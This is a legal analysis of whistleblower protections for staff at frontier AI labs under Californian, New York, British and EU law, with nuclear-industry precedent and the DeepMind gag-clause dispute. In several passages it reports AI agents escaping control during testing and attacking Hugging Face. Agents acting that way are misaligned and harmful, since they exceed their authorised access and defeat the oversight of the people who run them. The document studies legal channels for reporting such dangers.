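A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A lab could invoke this exception by arguing that its model only repeats what textbooks contain. Tests comparing novices who use the model with novices who use a search engine would be good evidence against that argument, and a safety tester is likely to have seen the results.

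The list of three pathways excludes some serious dangers. LawAI, criticising an earlier draft, gave the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. The enacted list does not clearly cover this danger either. It also does not cover a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, each too small to reach the threshold.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding any attack that a human directs the model to carry out. That would exclude the main danger in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, in which users can get a model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. But LawAI's reading may be too narrow, because a criminal who gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to work alone for two days has directed the attack but arguably has not supervised it.

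LawAI also worries that the casualty threshold will deter whistleblowers, who can't calculate how many people a new technology might kill. An employee who sees a model helping novices make a contagious pathogen can easily have reasonable cause to fear more than 50 casualties, but the damage would be harder to estimate if the employee saw agents breaking into company networks. New York sets no such threshold, and LawAI notes that the state's law can cover significant harm to even one person.

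### Recipients, contracts and the internal channel

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term might not include members of Congress. The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, although labs must send their own incident reports there. It also omits evaluators and journalists, since wider disclosure could expose trade secrets or help attackers.

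Receiving a warning does not give an agency the power to act on it. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a lab has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 does let the Attorney General pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

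SB 53 limits gag contracts more strongly than section 1102.5 does. Gantt, a Harvard law student, notes that SB 53 stops labs from using broad NDAs or non-disparagement agreements to get around its protections. A developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports SB 53 protects. The ban on enforcement should protect someone who signed an NDA before 2026. A separate provision bars developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports under section 1102.5, but it does not mention enforcing existing ones.

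OpenAI's 2024 release agreement left it unclear whether staff could send an agency an unprompted tip. The same wording in a safety tester's agreement today would violate SB 53 if it prevented the tester from volunteering a warning to the Attorney General.

However, no regulator polices these contracts the way the SEC does. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules, but not for violations of the section on gag clauses. The Attorney General could try the state's general unfair competition law instead. Otherwise, enforcement depends largely on employees complaining or suing.

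Developers must at least tell covered employees about their rights. They can post a notice in the workplace and separately inform new and remote staff, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. Individual notices would spare employees from guessing whether they are covered, because the lab has to decide who receives one, while a lab that posts a notice can leave that undecided.

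Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a qualifying danger or a violation of the transparency rules. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

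SB 53's reporting channel could make employees feel safer than they are. They need only good faith to use it, but they need reasonable cause for their concern to be protected by the law's ban on retaliation. If the company identified an employee whose fear was sincere but unreasonable, it could fire that employee without breaking the ban. LawAI adds that companies can probably work out who made a report when few people can use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying.

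### What a fired employee could recover

A covered employee who sues must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the firing. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

A court can also issue an injunction early in the case if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An injunction that restored the job would especially help foreign staff. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) warns that a worker who loses a job may also lose the visa that depends on it, and then struggle to pursue a claim.

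A 2023 California law, SB 497, also helps employees who report under section 1102.5. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of such a report, courts presume retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. SB 53 does not repeat this presumption, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not benefit from it.

Tech Policy Press criticises SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for claims. California's civil penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, which LawAI considers far too low to deter a large developer. Damages could be much larger. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. They think employees can probably recover lost equity under existing case law, but want legislators to make this explicit. Until they do, a lab could use the uncertainty to pressure someone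 in Kokotajlo's position.

### How safety frameworks create reportable violations

SB 53 helps employees outside its own whistleblower protections by giving them more violations to report. Section 1102.5 still covers every employee, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it. An engineer who isn't protected for reporting a danger itself may therefore be protected for reporting that the lab broke SB 53 in handling it.

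The most important new duty is for large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. For example, if a lab's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can help novices make a pathogen, and the lab releases such a model without them, it has broken its framework and therefore state law.

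SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or how the developers manage that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Securities law requires an employee to connect a false safety claim to investors, but under SB 53 a false claim to the public is enough.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LawAI argues that employees may report an incident themselves if they have reasonable cause to believe the company failed to report it.

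A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how little it may take to violate California's AI safety law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then released models without assigning any tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group counted at least three violations during the year. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and that it still based its approach to the most serious risks on a separate document.

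Proving the allegation doesn't require showing that a model was dangerous. An OpenAI engineer in California who had read both the framework and the release documents would have had reasonable cause to report the missing tiers to the Attorney General, even if a court later agreed with OpenAI. Outsiders found these omissions in public documents, but employees could discover less visible ones, such as a safeguard that the company described and never switched on.

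This route's weakness is that labs write their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that the companies choose the rules and the law requires only that they follow them. A vague framework is harder to violate than a detailed one. A lab can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An honest lab that followed a weak framework could release a dangerous model, and its engineers would have no violation to report.

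### New York's protection for reports of danger

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, included whistleblower protections when it was introduced, but an amendment removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk lists the lack of whistleblower protections among the act's main differences from SB 53. New York staff therefore have to rely on the state's general law.

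New York Labor Law section 740 protects an employee who reports an activity that they reasonably believe violates the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before January 2022, it protected only reports of actual violations that also created such a danger.

Section 740 covers more people than SB 53. It defines employees to include former employees and individual independent contractors, and it covers them whether or not the report was part of their job. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, which can be a federal, state or local agency, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a state legislature.

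Before going to a public body, employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the public faces imminent and serious danger, or if they reasonably believe that a supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows about the problem and won't act.

A lab's best defence would be that the danger was speculative. Courts have rarely applied section 740 to a technology that has not yet hurt anyone, but a similar phrase in the federal law for government whistleblowers gives some guidance. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

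Test results showing that a released model helps novices make a pathogen would satisfy these factors fairly well. The harm would be enormous and could happen soon, although its probability would be uncertain. A general fear that AI will escape human control in a few years would satisfy them less well, so an employee would be safer reporting a specific result from a specific model.

One weakness of Section 740 is that it doesn't ban gag clauses. An employer's lawsuit over an NDA might count as retaliation for a protected report, but the statute does not require the employer to remove the clause.

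Illinois's whistleblower law uses nearly the same standard as New York's. As LawAI explains, it protects employees in any industry who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Good faith is easier to show than the reasonable belief New York requires, but the main frontier labs have far fewer staff in Illinois.

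### Disclosure B for a tester, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose a lab's tests show that its model could help a novice cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. Three people learn of the results: a safety tester employed by the lab, an engineer on its advertising team, and an independent contractor who helped run the tests. Each warns a government agency.

| Person | California, no violation | California, lab also broke SB 53 | New York, no violation |
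|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by section 740 |
| Engineer on another team | Probably unprotected | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by section 740 |
| Contractor | Unprotected unless legally an employee | Unprotected unless legally an employee | Protected by section 740 |

In California, SB 53 covers the tester's warning to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it covers a warning to the Office of Emergency Services or the local police only if the tester suspects a violation of law. Including trade secrets adds risk, because the federal immunity for disclosing them applies only to reports of suspected violations. SB 53 should stop the lab from using its NDA to punish the report, but it does not clearly prevent a separate claim under federal trade secret law. Describing the danger would carry less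 risk than sending the full technical results.

The engineer in California has the weakest legal protection relative to what they know. They may understand the results as well as the tester does, but their job does not involve safety incidents. According to Gantt, an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. California courts require that policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. The engineer could cite SB 53 as the source, but the lab would reply that the legislature deliberately protected a smaller group.

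A more practical option is to check the lab's framework and public statements for a promise that the release broke. The engineer could also take the concern to a colleague on the safety team, who could report it with legal protection.

The contractor's best argument in California is that they are legally an employee. The state presumes that workers are employees unless the company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Testing models is plainly part of a frontier lab's business, although some professional services are exempt. Someone who worked full-time at the lab for months would have a reasonable case, but they would not know whether the law had protected their warning until that case was decided.

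If the contractor worked for an outside testing firm, section 1102.5 would protect them from retaliation by that firm for reporting the lab's violations, but it would not stop the lab from ending its contract with the firm.

### The laws in 2026

There is little public evidence that employees have used SB 53. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, but only from January 2027. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued under the law's whistleblower section.

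xAI fired Devin Kim three months before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not cover his case. If it had, the weapons proliferation he says he warned about might have counted as a catastrophic danger even if no violation had yet occurred. He would still have had to show that his engineering job made him a covered employee.

Three fired OpenAI employees say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). The employees do not appear to have brought a claim under SB 53 or section 1102.5. To do so, they would need to identify a protected report to a manager or agency, not just show that they were outspoken. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

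In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting by companies (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

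A company generally has to report an incident only after certain kinds of harm have occurred, but a covered employee may warn of a danger before anyone is hurt. A safety tester who noticed agents escaping in June could have reported it if they had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe large enough to meet SB 53's threshold. An engineer on another team would have needed to suspect a violation, such as a false public statement about how OpenAI controlled its tests.

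Employees' reports could be very useful to California. The state's Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding details about other incidents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). In the complaint, the Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Staff who know what happened could supply details that the state has not obtained by subpoena.

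### Federal attempts to override state AI law

The federal government could remove some of these protections. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which, according to Davis Polk, includes possible lawsuits against states over "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration would have to persuade a court that federal law already overrides it.

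Congress has more power to override the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws.

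The immediate federal threat to state laws has since receded. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reported in December that none of the three major proposals then before Congress, including one from Trahan, would override stronger state laws. None of the three had passed.

An override limited to AI laws would weaken protection for employees more in California than in New York. It could remove both SB 53's protection for reports of danger and the framework duties that give other employees a violation to report. California's section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, but it would again not protect an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law. New York's section 740 would probably survive too, and it would still protect that employee because it does not depend on a law about AI.

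## British and European law, tested on Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Californian and New York law gives little protection to staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. British law can protect a warning that people are in danger even if the lab has broken no law, and it sometimes protects people who give that warning to the press. It gives much weaker protection to ordinary criticism, which was the subject of a dispute over DeepMind's employment contracts in autumn 2026.

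### The dispute at DeepMind

On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some of DeepMind's British contracts ban staff from criticising the company for life. The non-disparagement clause in the contract the newspaper read continues after the employee leaves and has no end date (Spider's Web, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, 2026). Many staff had to sign to get the job, according to Wilkins, so they gave up the right to criticise DeepMind before they knew what they might want to criticise. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026).

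The clause became public through Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She then criticised the company in interviews despite the clause. She had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but said in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) that "being sued by Google is different".

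Another DeepMind researcher resigned over military work that month. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), the two departures prompted British colleagues to check their contracts. Dozens of employees then discussed the clause on an internal platform, some referring to George Orwell's *1984*. Two current employees told the Post anonymously that such clauses make it harder to inform the public about the possible effects of AI. One argued that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

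Google made two concessions. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google also removed the part covering former staff from new contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google removed the whole agreement from new contracts, but the more detailed accounts in Spider's Web and Radar Digital mention only the removal of the part about former staff. If they are right, new employees still may not criticise Google while working there.

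Neither concession changed the contracts that existing staff had signed. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google was looking to amend those as well. The report comes from a single newsletter that gives no source for the claim, so the change is far from certain. Steinhorn also reports that Liguori concluded from her own research that no other frontier lab has such a restrictive clause.

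Until Google amends the contracts, former staff have to rely on its promise. Under the English doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can stop a company from going back on a clear promise not to enforce a contractual right if someone has relied on that promise. A former employee who gave a critical interview after the announcement would have a reasonable defence, though it would depend on exactly what the executive said. Google could probably still withdraw the promise for future interviews by giving reasonable notice.

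About 1,200 DeepMind employees in London are also due to vote on forming a union. Even if they vote in favor, the union may have no right to negotiate over the clause. Britain's statutory procedure requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree otherwise, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is taking a similarly narrow view of what it must discuss.

### What British law voids

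Parliament added Britain's whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996 through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. To the extent that DeepMind's clause bars such disclosures, it has therefore been void since each employee signed it, whatever Google promises about enforcement, but the rest of the clause stands.

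A disclosure has to pass four tests to be protected:

1. The speaker must be a worker. This includes employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. It can also include people who have left. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the Act can protect a disclosure made after the job has ended.
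2. The speaker must disclose information. An opinion or a bare accusation isn't enough.
3. The speaker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed types of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, environmental damage and cover-ups. It also includes danger to "the health or safety of any individual", with no requirement that anyone has broken the law.
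4. The recipient must be someone the Act allows. The conditions are lightest for the employer, stricter for regulators and strictest for the press.

The reference to health or safety protects a warning about a lawful but dangerous model. The Act requires that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), which concerned a possible future breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as meaning more probable than not. That reading could be a problem for warnings about health or safety, because few AI researchers could show that a particular model will probably cause a catastrophe.

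But the Act requires only that danger be likely, not that anyone will probably be hurt. People living below a badly built dam are in danger even if it will probably hold. A tester whose results show that a released model helps novices make a pathogen can therefore reasonably believe that people are already in danger. An employee who thinks that some future model might escape control would find that belief harder to justify. No British tribunal appears to have decided either kind of case.

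The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. This could matter to DeepMind staff who object to military work, because revealing classified information may be an offence under the Official Secrets Act. Liguori worked in a different area and could criticise the contracts without using classified material.

### Warning a public body in Britain

Britain protects disclosure B, the warning to an agency about a lawful danger, most easily if the agency is a "prescribed person". These are agencies that the government has officially listed for particular subjects. The employee must reasonably believe that the subject is within the agency's listed responsibilities and that the information is substantially true.

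The list is a poor fit for AI, partly because Britain has no general AI regulator. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, would probably understand the results best, but it does not appear to be on the list. The closest match is the Health and Safety Executive, whose listed subjects include dangers to the public from people's work. Local councils, which enforce safety law in most offices, have a similar role. Members of Parliament are also on the list and can receive information on any subject that a listed regulator can.

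Oddly, a DeepMind tester would have a simpler claim to protection after sending results to an MP than after sending them to the AI Security Institute, the government's own AI experts. Disclosure to the Institute could still be protected, but only if it met the stricter conditions that apply to disclosure to the press.

The remedies are better than those under most of the American laws. Dismissing an employee for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, even if the employee has only just started, and compensation has no upper limit. The employee has seven days after the dismissal to ask the tribunal to keep their pay going until it decides the case.

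### Telling a journalist in Britain

British law offers two ways to protect disclosure D, in which a former employee gives the test results to a journalist. Both require a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, and neither protects someone who speaks for personal gain, such as by selling the story to a newspaper.

Section 43G also requires one of the following:

- The worker has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.
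- The worker reasonably expects the employer to punish them for telling it or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the subject, and the worker reasonably expects the employer to hide or destroy the evidence if told.

Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing and what the employer did about any earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. An employee who reveals details of a customer's contract could therefore have a weaker case than one who reveals Google's own test results.

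For a safety tester, the simplest way to qualify is to send managers a written warning before leaving. If the lab then releases the model without adding safeguards, the tester has met the first condition and has a good argument that going to the press was reasonable.

Section 43H lets a worker skip these steps if the problem is "of an exceptionally serious nature", as a danger of mass casualties plainly would be. But the tribunal decides for itself how serious the problem was, so an employee who misread the results and greatly overestimated the danger could lose protection under this section, even if the belief was honest and reasonable. Going directly to the press must also be reasonable, and a tribunal would be more sympathetic to someone who told a careful reporter about the danger than to someone who posted instructions for making a pathogen.

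European human rights law strengthens the former employee's position. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Raphaël Halet, a PwC employee whom Luxembourg had fined for giving a journalist clients' tax documents, which revealed legal but highly controversial tax arrangements. The court held that freedom of expression can protect disclosures about lawful conduct if they contribute to an important public debate. The judgment does not change the 1996 Act, but British courts take the court's case law into account and must interpret legislation consistently with human rights where they can.

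Section 43J deals only with agreements, so a lab could still sue under the general law of confidence, which protects secrets even without a contract. A court can reject such a claim if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. That defence should be strong for a short account of the danger and weaker for a full set of technical results.

### What remains of the lifetime clause

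Most criticism of an employer doesn't qualify as a protected disclosure, so it falls outside section 43J. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal used a hospital example to distinguish information from allegations. Telling managers that the wards have not been cleaned for two weeks conveys information, whereas telling them that they are breaking health and safety rules is only an allegation. The Court of Appeal warned against applying this distinction too rigidly in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), but a disclosure must still contain enough specific facts.

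A former DeepMind employee might say in an interview that the lab's safety culture is reckless and that its leaders care more about beating OpenAI than about safety. This is an opinion, and section 43J does not void DeepMind's ban on it. If the employee adds that the lab released a model after it had failed a named safety test, that statement may be protected. Someone without a lawyer would struggle to tell the two kinds of statement apart during an interview.

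Disclosure E, a former employee's criticism based on public facts, is mostly unprotected under this distinction. The information need not be secret, because the Act treats drawing people's attention to known facts as a disclosure. A former employee who assembled published test results to show a specific danger might therefore be protected, but one who used the same results to argue that DeepMind's managers had poor judgement probably would not be.

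Liguori's interviews show how much speech this leaves unprotected. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she said that Google had been warned, internally and by a consultancy, that its contract with Israel could facilitate human rights violations. She could argue that this was information about danger to people, since the Act also covers dangers abroad. She had raised the contract with her team, and told Breese that a manager had refused to let her discuss it at a team meeting. In the Ette Media interview, she also said that she was "disgusted by Google", the kind of remark that a non-disparagement clause can still forbid.

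Google might struggle to enforce even this part. A court must give particular weight to freedom of expression, and normally can't stop someone from publishing before a trial unless the employer is likely to win. To get more than token damages, Google would have to prove that the criticism caused a financial loss. A judge might also find that a lifetime ban on honest opinion violates public policy, though this argument is largely untested. These points make a lawsuit unattractive for Google, but they give a former employee little certainty.

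Section 43J is also weak because nobody enforces it in advance. No British agency can penalise DeepMind for the wording of its contracts, as the SEC can in the United States. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has warned lawyers in England and Wales not to draft NDAs that deter protected disclosures and can discipline those who do. This may influence lawyers, but it doesn't require DeepMind to rewrite its contracts or tell staff which parts are void.

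### British limits on NDAs about harassment

Britain has recently started to restrict gag clauses by subject, as American states did after #MeToo. The Employment Rights Act 2025, passed in December of that year, makes two relevant changes:

- Since April 2026, sexual harassment has been one of the subjects that can make a disclosure protected. Workers could often rely on other categories before, such as crime or breach of a legal obligation, but now they need not fit harassment into one of them.
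- A new section 202A will void agreements so far as they stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. Ministers must first decide which agreements to exempt, probably including some where the worker asks for confidentiality. As of early December 2026, the section does not appear to be in force.

Since October 2025, a separate law, the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, has voided NDAs to the extent that they stop victims of crime from speaking to the police, lawyers, support services and certain others.

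Section 202A will be much simpler to use than section 43J because it does not restrict whom the worker may tell. Once it takes effect, a DeepMind employee could tell a newspaper about discrimination without meeting the conditions in section 43G, but a colleague with evidence that a model could help kill thousands of people would still have to meet them.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019 and required member states to put it into national law by December 2021, although many were late. Britain left the EU before that deadline, so the Directive does not protect someone employed in London under British law. It does matter to staff in cities such as Dublin and Paris, where several frontier labs have offices.

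Under Article 24 of the Directive, no contract, company policy, condition of employment or agreement to arbitrate future disputes can waive or limit a whistleblower's rights. Article 21 protects people from liability for breaking a duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. This protection covers trade secret claims as well as contract claims, which makes it stronger than section 43J.

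Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to. In Ireland, this is a criminal offence. A prosecutor could argue that putting an unlawful gag clause in a contract is an attempt to hinder reports. If a court agreed, the clause would be prohibited as well as void. No Irish court appears to have ruled on this argument.

The Directive protects former staff, contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They may report within the company or go directly to an authority. Under Article 15, they may go public in any of these situations:

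1. They reported to an authority, and it took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example a risk of irreversible damage.
3. They have reasonable grounds to expect retaliation if they report to an authority, or to think that it is unlikely to deal with the breach properly.

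The danger condition suits catastrophic risk well because it covers manifest dangers as well as imminent ones, so an employee with clear evidence need not show that disaster is about to happen. Unlike the British rules, Article 15 has no general test of whether going public was reasonable and does not exclude people who are paid for their story.

The Directive's main limitation is that it covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, data protection and consumer protection. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically violating them, but the employee still needs to identify a relevant EU rule. Some countries go further, including Ireland, which also protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, and France, which protects reports of threats to the general interest.

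### Reporting breaches of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is much more relevant to employees at frontier labs. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act.

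In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not Article 87. The extension appears to have taken effect on time. Employees may still have difficulty relying on it if their country has not updated its whistleblower law, because a directive normally needs national legislation before it binds a private employer. They could argue that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, and that national courts should read their own law in line with it.

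The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks changes the analysis of disclosure B. In California, a lab can release a dangerous model without breaking the law if its own safety framework is weak enough. In the EU, a lab has probably breached the AI Act if it releases a model without adequate safeguards, knowing that the model can help novices make a biological weapon. Evidence of the danger is therefore also evidence of a violation. The lab could reply that its safeguards were adequate, but the employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe they were not.

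The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. For the first eight months, the Directive did not specifically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, so early users of the channel took a larger risk.

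The AI Office can do more with a warning than California's Attorney General can. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or announced any action prompted by one.

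A DeepMind employee in London can use this channel too, because the AI Act applies to Google's models on the EU market. British law would treat a breach of the Act as a breach of a legal obligation, even though the Act is foreign law. But the AI Office does not appear to be a prescribed person in Britain, so the employee would have to satisfy section 43G or 43H, the same sections that cover disclosures to a newspaper. Google has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories not to retaliate against people who give authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. This commitment would help to embarrass Google if it sued, but it is less useful to a dismissed employee than a right they could enforce at a tribunal.

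### Disclosures B, D and E in three places

The table uses Ireland as the EU state because its law covers dangers to health as well as breaches of EU rules.

| Disclosure | London | Dublin | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: warns an agency of a lawful danger | Protected if the agency is listed for that danger; harder otherwise | Protected, with a state office to redirect reports | Protected for safety staff under SB 53; probably not for most others |
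| D: gives test results to a journalist | Protected if the danger is exceptionally serious, or after an internal warning, and if going to the press was reasonable | Protected if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if earlier reports led to no proper action | Generally unprotected unless the results reveal unlawful conduct |
| E: criticises the lab from public facts | Mostly unprotected | Mostly unprotected | Mostly unprotected |

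For B, Dublin has a practical advantage over London. An employee there who does not know which agency is responsible can write to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes the report to a suitable authority or handles it if there is none. In London, employees have to choose the recipient themselves and must meet stricter conditions if they choose wrongly.

The difference is greatest for D. A former tester in London or Dublin would have a good chance of protection if they had warned managers and regulators and waited for a response before describing the danger to a reporter. In California, the same person would have to identify a violation of law to be protected.

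None of these legal systems gives E much help. The preamble to the EU Directive excludes from protection information that is already fully in the public domain, and British law protects disclosures of facts about danger rather than opinions about management. A former employee who wants to criticise a lab's safety culture would be best protected if the lab deleted the clause, as DeepMind's staff have asked Google to do.

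## Federal AI whistleblower proposals and the nuclear industry precedent

British law can protect an employee who warns of a danger even when the employer has broken no law, but no US federal statute does this for staff at AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would do so, but it is less strict about gag clauses than a rule that federal regulators wrote for nuclear plants in 1990. The nuclear rule is the closest existing model for AI because it is meant to get safety information to a regulator before an accident.

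### The settlements at Comanche Peak

In 1978 Congress amended the Energy Reorganization Act to protect nuclear workers who report safety problems. Under the provision, originally section 210 and now section 211, a worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to restore the job and pay compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, can't compensate the worker but can punish the employer, according to OSHA (1998), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency.

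Employers often settled these complaints, and some made silence a condition of the settlement. Joseph Macktal, an electrical foreman, raised safety questions about two reactors under construction at Comanche Peak in Texas, and alleged that the builder, Brown & Root, had forced him to quit. In January 1987 Brown & Root settled for $35,000, of which $20,000 went to his lawyers. *NRC Knew of Whistle-Blower Payment* (Peterson, 1989) reported that the agreement forbade Macktal to testify voluntarily at the plant's licensing hearings and required him to resist subpoenas. A Senate subcommittee also found a $30,000 payment to an employee of Gibbs & Hill, another contractor at the plant. Brown & Root later became part of KBR, the company in the SEC's first gag-clause case.

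In December 1988, the NRC knew about Macktal's settlement and saw nothing unlawful in it. By late April 1989, with the Senate investigating, it was warning plant operators that such agreements were "not acceptable". It also asked nuclear plants, their contractors and other major licence holders to check their contracts. *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989), the NRC's file on the rule that followed, reports that the first replies identified more than a dozen agreements with restrictive or questionable wording. Some of the agreements had settled ordinary lawsuits rather than whistleblower complaints. A regulator with similar authority over AI labs could find out within months how common their gag clauses are.

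On 18 July 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed banning gag clauses. The same day, the Secretary of Labor decided *Polizzi v. Gibbs & Hill*, a case about a settlement that let a worker take every safety concern to the NRC but barred him from volunteering as a witness in its proceedings. The Secretary held that even this restriction violated public policy and refused to enforce it.

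The *Polizzi* decision voided the clause, but the NRC still wanted to prohibit such clauses so that nobody would have to guess which ones violated public policy. An employer may lose little when a clause is merely void, because it can concede the point years later, when the testimony no longer matters. In *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), for example, the company defended the settlement by arguing that its own clause was "entirely moot and unenforceable", partly because Macktal had already told government agencies everything he knew.

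### What the nuclear rule forbids

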